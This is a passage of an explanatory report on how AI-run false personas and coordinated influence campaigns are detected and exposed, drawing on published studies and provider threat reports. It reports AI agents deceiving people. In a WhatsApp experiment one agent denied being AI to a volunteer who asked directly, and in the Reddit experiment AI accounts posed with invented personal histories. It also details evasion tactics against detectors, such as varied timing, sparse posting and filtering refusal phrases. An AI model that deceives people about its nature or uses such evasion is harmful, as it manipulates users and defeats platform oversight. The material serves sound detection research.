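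The shortcut may exaggerate this decline, because a model that writes both sides sees 100 turns of its own style, whereas a real partner would keep supplying human messages for it to imitate. It could also understate the decline, because GPT-4's generated conversations consisted largely of agreement, and a real partner might have asked awkward questions about the persona's life. The models are also several generations old, so the table can't show how quickly a persona in late 2026 would become detectable.

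### Four days on a Mastodon server

In an early experiment, *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) gave people days instead of minutes to notice bots. They set up a private server with Mastodon, social media software similar to Twitter. They wrote ten personas, several based on fake accounts from real political operations, and ran each one on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2. The resulting 30 bots discussed world news with students who were playing the same personas. The accounts had names like "User1" and no photographs or biographies.

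The study ran in three rounds of four days each. Every bot answered the opening posts, and then 25 percent of the bots continued the discussion in the first round, 10 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third. After each round, participants marked the accounts they thought were bots, and they could reread the discussion as they did so. The results combine 36 surveys from 26 people.

Participants classified only 42 percent of accounts correctly, worse than guessing, mostly because they were reluctant to call anyone a bot. They marked only 21 to 25 percent of the bots, depending on the model, and the bots they missed apparently made up 55 percent of all verdicts. This implies that about 70 percent of the accounts they judged were bots, so a participant who marked every account as a bot would have been right about 70 percent of the time. Only about 3 percent of verdicts were false accusations,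 which means participants marked roughly one human account in ten as a bot. They were therefore about twice as likely to mark a bot as a human account, a likelihood ratio far too low to justify banning anyone.

The choice of persona mattered much more than the choice of model. Participants were most suspicious of a cheerful, humorous persona who encouraged young people to vote, and least suspicious of two female personas with strong opinions and a talent for planning.

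Participants said they had noticed rigid or repetitive replies, perfect grammar, too many emojis and hashtags, and strange word choices or analogies, which are all matters of style. Contradictions are not among the reported cues, although the bots had no memory of earlier conversations and could easily have contradicted themselves. The human participants were also playing invented characters, which would have made inconsistency a poor clue. Radivojevic and colleagues did not report accuracy by round and reassigned the accounts between rounds, so the study can't show whether people improved as they got to know an account.

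*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put several people and several AIs in group chats, and the people were still too ready to answer "human". Half of the participants they identified as human were AIs, even though the AIs' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, which averaged 5.3 words.

### Seven days on WhatsApp

The longest controlled test among these studies lasted a week. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran it for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, in which criminals build a victim's trust over weeks or months before asking for money. They had 22 volunteers spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each of two partners on WhatsApp. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had a detailed backstory, summaries of each previous day and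 the latest 20 messages.

The agent sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself a second time. It apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteers accepted the excuse. Some volunteers doubted at times that their partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. One volunteer, who wrote afterwards "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", had asked directly whether the partner was using AI and believed the denial.

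By the end of the week, the volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 10 of the 22 did so for the AI, compared with 4 for the human. Part of the difference may be because the human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their regular work. The sample was also small, and another ten volunteers had dropped out.

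When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Guessing would do that well less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the conversations must have contained plenty of evidence. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias, because once people knew an AI was involved, they reinterpreted oddities they had previously explained away.

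The change in the prior odds could also explain it. Suppose a week of oddities has a combined likelihood ratio of 10. If a volunteer knows that exactly one of two partners is an AI, the probability that the odd one is the AI rises from 50 to 91 percent, which is close to 20 out of 22. If a volunteer starts out thinking that only 1 percent of such partners are AIs, the same evidence raises the probability to just 9 percent, so the volunteers could have noticed every oddity and still believed their new friends were human.

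### Four months on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, to measure how persuasive language models are. People on the forum post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The moderators later listed 13 still-active accounts and said that Reddit had already removed others. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, says there were dozens of accounts in total.

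The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the text of the post. A personalised one also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the software generated 16 candidates, chose one in a knockout tournament judged by a model, and usually posted it about 15 minutes later. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

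The researchers analysed 478 replies, after leaving out posts that their authors had deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and the third kind 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for ordinary users' replies.

Many of the comments included invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" about Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In other comments, the AI posed as a trauma counsellor and as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

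According to the researchers' summary, users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. Members who were suspicious may have thought they weren't allowed to say so, which weakens this as evidence that nobody noticed. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop members from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, apparently without recognising the experiment. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company said it learned of the experiment only afterwards.

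In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025, a month after learning of it from the researchers. They objected that nobody had consented to take part, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had profiled individual users to influence them. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

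The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter review, but it described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025) and threatened legal action. The researchers then dropped the study.

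### Stories that no single person could have lived

The same operator was behind the quoted stories of the rape survivor, the Black man and the shelter worker, but they came from different accounts. Three real people could have written them, so a reader who saw all three would have found no contradiction. The published examples include no contradictions within a single account. The Black man's story came from an account named genevievestrome, but this is weak evidence of a false persona because people choose usernames for all sorts of reasons.

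Individual accounts may well have contradicted themselves too. In describing their software, the researchers mention the post, the poster's guessed attributes and the candidate replies, but no record of what an account had previously said about itself. If there was no such record, the model would have had to make up new personal details to suit each argument. Anyone could have checked for contradictions, because the comment histories were public.

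A typical reader would have been unlikely to see an account contradict itself. If an account makes contradictory comments in two different threads and a reader opens 5 percent of the forum's threads at random, the chance of seeing both comments is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. Among 20,000 such readers, about 50 would see both, possibly weeks apart and under a username they had no reason to remember. People in a debate forum also mainly look at whether an argument is good. A personal story at the start of a comment makes the comment more persuasive, but the story isn't what they are discussing.

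### Why readers accept the oddities they see

Ruth's regular correspondents on the Hull forum would see more of her than that, and some might remember that she had no children. The WhatsApp experiment suggests that they would still accept an explanation for the grandson. Such trust is usually sensible, because one contradiction is weak evidence when few accounts are AI-operated. A neighbour who accused Ruth of being an AI because of the grandson would probably be wrong, and would insult a real bus driver.

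Trusting readers can miss a pattern when they excuse each oddity and then forget it, because they judge each new one as if it were the first. Across these experiments, people mostly cited tone, grammar, emojis and message length, which an operator can change with a short instruction. They seldom looked for incoherence by comparing what an account said on different days.

Checking takes effort, and readers have little reason to do it. Even the students on the Mastodon server, who knew there were bots and could reread everything, reported only stylistic clues. None of these studies recorded how often people opened an account's history, or tested whether they would spot bots better if they saw the account's claims about itself listed by date. For Ruth, such a list would put "no children" a few lines above the grandson, and the early shift next to the posts at eight and nine in the morning.

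## Comparing accounts with one another

A dated list of Ruth's claims would not show that two other accounts, a student and a shopkeeper, told her story about the broken ticket machine with the same wrong fare. Each of those accounts might be consistent on its own, but all three are suspect because they are more alike than independent people would probably be. In larger groups, even weak similarities can add up, because thirty accounts form 435 pairs. But strangers also read the same news and post at the same hours, so an investigator first has to work out how much similarity to expect among unrelated accounts.

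### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out what is now the standard method:

1. Choose a trace, which is something accounts do or display that could reveal a common operator, such as the links they share, their images, their posting times or the order of their hashtags. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
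2. Record which account used which item, and give rare items more weight. It means little that two accounts mention the same celebrity.
3. Connect each pair of accounts according to how similar their items are, and remove the weak connections.
4. Look for clusters among the remaining connections, and read what those accounts posted.

They tried this on five sets of Twitter data. In tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections, they looked for accounts that posted the same series of at least five hashtags on the same day, and found 1,809. They reasoned that an operator might have a language model reword every post but would probably keep the hashtags. In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, images connected 315 accounts in three clusters, one that supported the protests and two that opposed them.

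Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5 or 1 percent of connections between accounts in three of the five studies. A fixed percentage always leaves some connections, even if every account is independent. They therefore suggested a null model as a future improvement. It would estimate how similar accounts would be if they acted independently.

### Four accounts on the Hull forum

Suppose that in May forum members linked to 200 different web pages, all equally popular, and that Ruth, the student and the shopkeeper each linked to 10 of them, while a retired teacher who posts all day linked to 100. If two accounts choose their pages independently, the expected number of pages they share is the product of their totals divided by 200.

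| Pair | Pages in common | Expected by chance | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and the student | 5 | 0.5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Ruth and the shopkeeper | 4 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,700 |
| The student and the shopkeeper | 4 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Ruth and the teacher | 6 | 5 | 37% |
| The student and the teacher | 5 | 5 | 63% |
| The shopkeeper and the teacher | 4 | 5 | 83% |

The teacher is Ruth's closest match by number of shared pages alone, but the chance model removes all three of the teacher's connections and leaves a cluster of Ruth, the student and the shopkeeper.

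This result is strong evidence only because the wrong fare had already made the moderator suspect those three accounts. A moderator who searched a whole forum of 1,000 accounts would compare 499,500 pairs. If every account had linked to ten pages, about 290 of those pairs would have at least four pages in common by chance, even if every member were honest.

### What counts as chance

Real pages are not equally popular, and real accounts differ in how much they post. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, built a chance model that allows for both. In principle, it shuffles the record of who shared what, so that each account keeps its number of posts and each item keeps its popularity. The software simulates 100,000 such similarities for a pair's activity levels and counts how many are at least as high as the real one. If that number is β,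 the pair's p-value is

p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000).

In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, because accounts that use hundreds of popular hashtags are bound to overlap.

To rank accounts by suspicion, Silva and colleagues multiplied the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, and then multiplied the results across all of an account's partners. The average AUC over nine past operations from six countries was about 0.75. It was close to 1 for a Venezuelan operation, but only 0.34 for an Iranian one, whose accounts looked less coordinated than the ordinary accounts used for comparison. About half of the operations' accounts had too little activity to be scored.

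The definition of chance matters even more for timing. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested whether pairs of accounts acted on the same item unusually close together, across 26 operations and seven kinds of action, such as replying or sharing a link. One of its four chance models assumed only that each account was active over a certain period. Another also allowed for the burst of activity when an item goes viral. Theory predicted easy detection in 36 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the model. Under the model that allowed for viral bursts, half of the cases showed no signal, partly because many items in the data had only two users.

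They also worked out how strong the similarity has to be for a group to be detectable. Each pair gets a score of −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. A fast test can detect a fairly small group of k accounts among n if the average score within the group is above roughly

√n / (k − 1).

On a forum with 1,000 accounts, a group of 10 needs an average pair score of 3.5 to be detected, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 1 in 90. A group of 30 needs an average of only 1.1, a p-value of about 1 in 8. An operator who adds accounts therefore has to make each pair less alike to stay hidden. Checking every possible group would detect weaker signals, but 1,000 accounts contain more than 10²³ possible groups of ten.

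Combining traces also lowers the required score, in theory by half for four independent traces of equal strength. The gain in real operations was smaller because a typical pair of accounts had acted on the same items in only one or two of the seven ways.

An investigator can use these thresholds to judge whether a group is present, but identifying its members is at least as hard. Iannucci and colleagues found an unusually dense cluster in nearly every case, including many where the cluster did not match the operation, so a dense cluster alone is poor evidence of a hidden operator.

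### The argument about AI swarms

All of those operations predate today's language models. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that the next ones will be much harder to find. Their article appeared in *Science* in January 2026, and its 22 authors include Filippo Menczer, who also worked on the standard method and on Silva's chance model. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

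- Its agents have lasting identities and memories.
- They work towards common goals but vary their tone and content.
- They adjust as they go to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies.
- They need very little human supervision.
- They can operate on several platforms.

The first two properties weaken older detectors. An account with a long history doesn't look like a new one set up for one campaign, and accounts that vary both their wording and their posting times don't appear to act in unison. The article mixes observations with predictions and describes the routes to political harm as conditional.

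| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Russia's Internet Research Agency had limited reach on Twitter in 2016 | Data: 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout |
| Language models can change people's beliefs | Data from laboratory experiments |
| AI already plays a part in election interference | Observed deepfakes in four countries' 2024 campaigns, which are not evidence of swarms |
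| One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt to feedback | Forecast from advances in AI agents |
| Swarms could evade detectors that look for synchrony | Forecast, which a later experiment partly supports |
| Swarms could create a false impression of majority opinion | Forecast that depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts |

The first proposed defence is constant monitoring for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits. Platforms could also label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm, for users who choose this. Simulated swarms would help test detectors before real swarms appear. Other proposals are stronger proof of identity, an international "AI Influence Observatory" to pool evidence, and rules that stop platforms from earning money from swarm activity. The most controversial proposal is to have clearly labelled AI agents answer a campaign with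 accurate information.

The proposals are largely untested, and Schroeder and colleagues describe several weaknesses. Identity checks could endanger dissidents and exclude people without documents, and a government could use "defensive" agents against its critics. Schroeder and colleagues also expect attackers to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements. No defence will stop every swarm, so the aim is to make swarms more expensive and easier to expose.

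### Simulated campaigns

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents coordinate without a human telling them how. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, they put 50 agents on a simulated social network. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. In one version the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In a second they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly discussed tactics and received a joint plan.

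| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | not applicable |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

When the campaigners knew who their teammates were, their network changed nearly as much as when they planned together. But most of the difference in post similarity between campaigners and ordinary agents appeared even when the campaigners knew only the goal, as expected of agents with the same instructions.

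Orlando and colleagues measured traces that detectors use but did not run a detector. Their campaigners were also not told to avoid detection, so the figures describe a swarm that was not trying to hide. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger simulator, which handles up to 100,000 agents. It measures how a campaign reaches simulated people and shifts their beliefs, but does not test whether anyone could detect the campaign.

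### Different voices with one aim

An operator wants personas to seem unrelated even though they serve the same purpose. Varying their wording is easy, but the accounts may still share links, posting times, targets or arguments. The best test of these remaining similarities is *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), which added invented campaigns to real data from 195 Telegram channels (feeds that broadcast posts to subscribers) covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. Most campaigns had ten channels. Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day, plus either one or four that pushed the campaign's claim.

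| What the detector compares | AUC on an easy campaign | AUC on a harder one |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Words in common | Reworded claims about invented organisations: 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours: 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

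A detector that compared links was also perfect when the campaign shared a link, but useless otherwise. Varied text and timing therefore defeated at least these older detectors, as forecast.

Comparing meaning worked because every channel in a campaign had to make the same claim. The software counts posts with similar meanings, in English or Russian, that different channels publish within six hours of each other. It found every campaign that made its claim four times a day, even when each channel wrote in its own voice or half the channels wrote in another language.

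Posting less often was a better way to hide. With one vague claim a day, the AUC still looked good, but on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. When each channel also used its own voice, catching eight of the ten campaign channels meant flagging 16.6 percent of the genuine ones, or about 32 channels, so only a fifth of the flags would be correct. To hide this way, the operator has to give up three quarters of the campaign's messages.

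Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, found a similar conflict between reach and concealment. They trained simulated accounts, based on 20 real Twitter campaigns, to choose the emotion, type and timing of their posts while a detector learned to catch them. Accounts that learned to seek engagement became easier to catch because they took up the fast, emotional retweeting typical of past campaigns. But accounts that had learned to attract engagement before training against the detector kept their advantage after they also learned to evade it.

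Tian and Rizoiu's detector judges accounts one at a time, but their results suggest that group methods that learn from past campaigns may also do poorly on unfamiliar ones. Existing detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate, when they trained and tested them on the same country's operations, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on another country's. Training against the adaptive accounts raised the new detector's F1 on unfamiliar operations from 0.62 to 0.81.

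Comparing the meaning of posts could fail completely if the accounts shared a purpose but made different claims. The University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview had no common claim because each argued against whatever a member had just posted. An investigator would have needed other evidence, such as the delay before each reply. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test campaigns whose accounts support one aim with different arguments. Such campaigns would probably be harder to detect than one that posts ten versions of the same rumour.

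The method also depends on genuine users being varied. When the two researchers placed their campaigns in a simulated Telegram, where one language model wrote for the ordinary channels too, the AUC for meaning fell to about 0.6. By the detector's measure, the ordinary channels there were about 40 times more alike than the real ones. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than before, which diluted the signal. Heavy use of the same few AI assistants could make real campaigns harder to detect, although people who write with AI will not become as uniform as 100 copies of one model reacting to the same news.

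### Activists, fans and colleagues

The main objection to all these methods is that honest people coordinate too. The largest cluster in the midterm data had 404 accounts, whose users were campaigning for stricter gun laws. They posted through an app that sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. Fans also organise to get a song into the charts, and employees share their company's announcements. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends can produce the same patterns without an organiser.

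*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate properties. Activists can be coordinated and authentic, while a single fake account is inauthentic but not coordinated. According to the paper, researchers have been good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic. Coordination also does not show that AI is involved. In two of the three studies where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores on Botometer or its simpler version, though those scores may be unreliable.

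Some campaigns are centrally organised but carried out by real supporters. *Trend Alert* (2021) examined hashtag campaigns before an Indian general election, in which an organisation asked supporters to post on a given subject. Most participants joined only one or two campaigns, which suggests they were real people helping when it suited them. Of the 50 who joined more than ten, 16 described themselves as members of the social media wing of the governing party, the BJP, and six were official accounts of its politicians. A reader who saw one of the hashtags trending would not have known that a party had organised it.

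A better model of how similar accounts would be by chance removes some false alarms. It can allow for popular items, busy accounts and daily routines, but Silva and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can still mistake shared interests for coordination. Comparing suspect accounts with similar genuine ones also helps. Iannucci and colleagues cite work by Valeria Pantè and others in which apparent coordination between different states' operations no longer had statistical support once ordinary accounts were included. The comparison has to cover unusual days, because *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that legitimate communities set off false alarms when they reacted to real-world events.

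Investigators can also look for traces that are less ambiguous than a shared opinion because they rarely have an innocent explanation. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that took the same username within five days, which a fan club would have little reason to do. However, a careful operator can avoid leaving such traces. Combining coordination with a measure of propaganda may also identify harmful groups, but sincere activists can spread propaganda too.

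False alarms are also uneven across groups. In the search for quiet campaigns on Telegram, the detector wrongly flagged 30 percent of the channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that relay the same sources resemble each other whether or not anyone directs them. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels repeated the campaign's claim, and the detector flagged several of them as members. A platform that removed every channel in such a cluster would also punish people the campaign had deceived.

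Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using account histories and who influenced whom to distinguish a campaign's own accounts from people it has persuaded, though they did not test this. On the Hull forum, the moderator could check whether the student and the shopkeeper had posted about other subjects before May, and whether all three accounts belong to the same residents' group. A group newsletter could explain the shared links and the wrong fare, but not why Ruth described being stuck in traffic on a bridge that was closed.

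## How real operations were exposed

Companies, journalists and researchers have exposed many operations that used language models to create or run false personas. Their published reports are the best available evidence of what exposes such personas in practice. None of the reports on the cases below traces the start of the investigation to a persona that had contradicted its own life story. Most operators revealed themselves to the company whose model they were using, or left the same traces on many accounts.

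### Refusals posted by mistake

An error that operators now rarely make exposed one early operation. In *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. Most of the accounts they found belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. Others had apparently published a refusal by accident, and some of these promoted the same few websites. They followed the links and identified a network of 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8 after one of the sites. These accounts later became the bots in the Fox8-23 dataset.

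A posted refusal is an extreme form of incoherence, because an account that claims to be a person reveals that it is a program. One such post is enough to detect it, without months of posts to compare. The AI-text detectors of 2023 could not reliably tell the network's other posts from human ones, so the network might have gone unnoticed without the refusals. An operator can catch such phrases with a simple text search, so the absence of refusals is no longer evidence that an account is human.

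### What a model provider can see

A company that runs a model can see the instructions used to generate a post with it. For example, members of a Hull forum might see a user named Ruth complain about potholes. If a model wrote the complaint, its provider may also see that someone asked, in another language, for ten complaints about potholes in the voice of a bus driver.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes operators who posed as Americans from various backgrounds and as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. One of them uploaded a work report about building trustworthy everyday personas and keeping accounts active for a long time. The personas may have been consistent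 in public, but they did not match the operators' ChatGPT sessions, which other users could not see.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a similar mismatch. Several ChatGPT users drafted emails from a consulting firm supposedly based in Hong Kong, but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China. They were also mostly active during mainland business hours, though this is much weaker evidence because Hong Kong is in the same time zone.

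Some operators told the model who they were. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers to register with Claude, then repeatedly named their employers and locations in conversation, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In a Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI exposed, one worker gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

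Providers can also search the internet for text that their models wrote. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Each tweet would have looked unremarkable to someone reading only that account. The matches are strong evidence of a common source, although OpenAI could not establish how the text reached the accounts, which also appear to have posted other material. One tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers, so audience size probably mattered much more than the writing.

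Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and two after outside tips. One tip, from OpenAI, led to an operator in Kenya who ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The other came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic describes only in general terms what its systems respond to, such as requests to plan a campaign or choose its targets, so outsiders cannot judge how often those systems flag legitimate campaign managers.

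Providers risk banning innocent users because many requests are ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts, such as requests to translate a text or build a website, that may be innocent or part of an operation. If a provider banned everyone who asked for posts in somebody else's voice, it would ban novelists and advertising agencies. Providers also can't see how text is used after it leaves their service, so both companies rely on public posts and other firms' data to find out.

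### Traces shared by many accounts

The best example of an operation exposed by its coordination is a set of about 70 invented local news sites in Anthropic's report. Each had its own X account and articles signed by reporters who did not exist. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote real ones to suit particular audiences, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, Anthropic noticed that they had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

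Other evidence supported the same conclusion. The operator had registered the sites' domains from France within a ten-week period and ran all the sites from a single software deployment. More than 250 X accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, commented on the articles or spread them. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who had paid for it.

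Checking any one of these newsrooms for contradictions might have revealed nothing. Each looked like a partisan news site with unfamiliar reporters, and many real sites fit that description. The three-minute gap was visible only to someone who compared the sites, and an operator can avoid it by spreading the articles over several hours. The single deployment is better evidence. Honest publishers often use the same hosting company, but newsrooms on different continents that claim to be independent have little reason to share one deployment.

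OpenAI's June report shows how investigators can follow connections to accounts that apparently never used the company's models. One group of X accounts posted ChatGPT-written comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs. A second group falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of the second group's posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so a search for matching text would have missed them. But the second group kept amplifying the first, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours.

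OpenAI then checked every account that had quoted that tweet. All of them looked inauthentic. They were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a few times. If ordinary users had quoted the tweet too, the overlap could easily have been a coincidence. Many genuine new users would also fit this description, but it was suspicious that every account did. X appears to have suspended them all without knowing of OpenAI's assessment.

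An account's creation date is less useful when an operator prepares accounts in advance. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and kept each one active for a while before using it in a campaign. Its dashboard let users choose how many artificial views to send to a target, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic found the operation through its internal detections and linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul.

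### Claims that outside records contradict

Dr Manuel Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and worked at an international centre for political studies. The name appeared on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites. The articles generally praised Russia and criticised Western countries. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research archive or the university's library. The photograph published with the name also appeared on an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

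This search checked the persona against outside facts, as a moderator could do with the bridge in Hull. Suppose that 95 percent of people with a doctorate from Bergen appear in those records. An invented graduate would almost never appear, so a missing entry has a likelihood ratio of about 1/0.05, or 20, in favour of an invented doctorate. No public archive lists everyone who has driven a bus in Hull, so a similar search for Ruth would prove very little.

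OpenAI started its investigation because of a lead from Meta, not because of the missing records. An earlier online report had also already said that Godsin did not exist. OpenAI knew AI was involved because it had the ChatGPT account used to write many of the articles, and the missing records could not have shown this.

Scammers posing as lawyers who could recover money lost in earlier scams came closer to contradicting their own life stories, because some of the same "attorneys" appeared at several supposedly separate law firms. OpenAI also found no evidence that the firms had licences, and some of their street addresses did not seem to exist. A victim who searched for the lawyer's name could have found the conflict, but the scammers were looking for people desperate to get their savings back. They also used ChatGPT to make fake bar membership cards and registration records, so a victim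 would have needed to check with the bar association rather than rely on documents from the lawyer.

Editors can also miss false authors. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed an Iranian operation it called Bogus Bylines. The operators placed almost 100 articles in publications around the world under the names of seven invented writers, and used ChatGPT to revise articles in English. Mina (2026) recounts in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that one of these writers, the supposed freelancer Ervin B. Hoskins, appeared in a small Florida newspaper, on Daily Kos and in Middle East Monitor. The writers averaged about 14 articles each, so an editor would have had plenty of text to compare, but very few facts about the writer's life, because opinion columns are mostly about other subjects.

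The Russian operation in the same report was harder to expose through its personas because most of the people in it were real. It ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to be a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. A false persona named Mia Clark apparently controlled the centre. Its local employees seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They would have passed any test of a consistent life story. The Russian operation was also the more serious of the two. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, reports that OpenAI rated it 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 that measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

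### Remote workers with borrowed skills

A colleague sees much more of a persona than a newspaper reader does. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. They asked it for professional backgrounds and interview answers, then relied on it for code and messages to colleagues. About 80 percent of their Claude use was consistent with holding a job. The workers were people with constant AI assistance, not autonomous agents, but a model wrote much of what their employers read.

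Anthropic recreated some of their questions. One user asked which country the name Isabella Martinez suggested and wanted an example of an Australian phone number. Another did not understand a message about the first picnic of the season. Anyone who saw these questions would have doubted that the person was an experienced engineer from Sydney. The employer saw only the polished answers, which hid the gaps in knowledge that unexpected questions are meant to reveal.

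Anthropic says it found many of the accounts through recent public reporting and more through intelligence from other organisations. It does not credit a contradiction in anyone's biography. An employer can check a degree against university records or ask to meet in person, but the location of a worker's computer is a less reliable check. US prosecutors have convicted people who kept company laptops running in American homes so that workers abroad appeared to be in the country.

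### Country labels

Location is one of the few parts of a persona that a platform can check without questioning anyone. Facebook shows where the managers of some pages are, which helped OpenAI examine pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. One of them, El Horizonte, gave an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook listed its managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The pages were part of a campaign supporting Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a similar mismatch, in which ChatGPT accounts in Russia promoted an "expert community" supposedly based in Israel.

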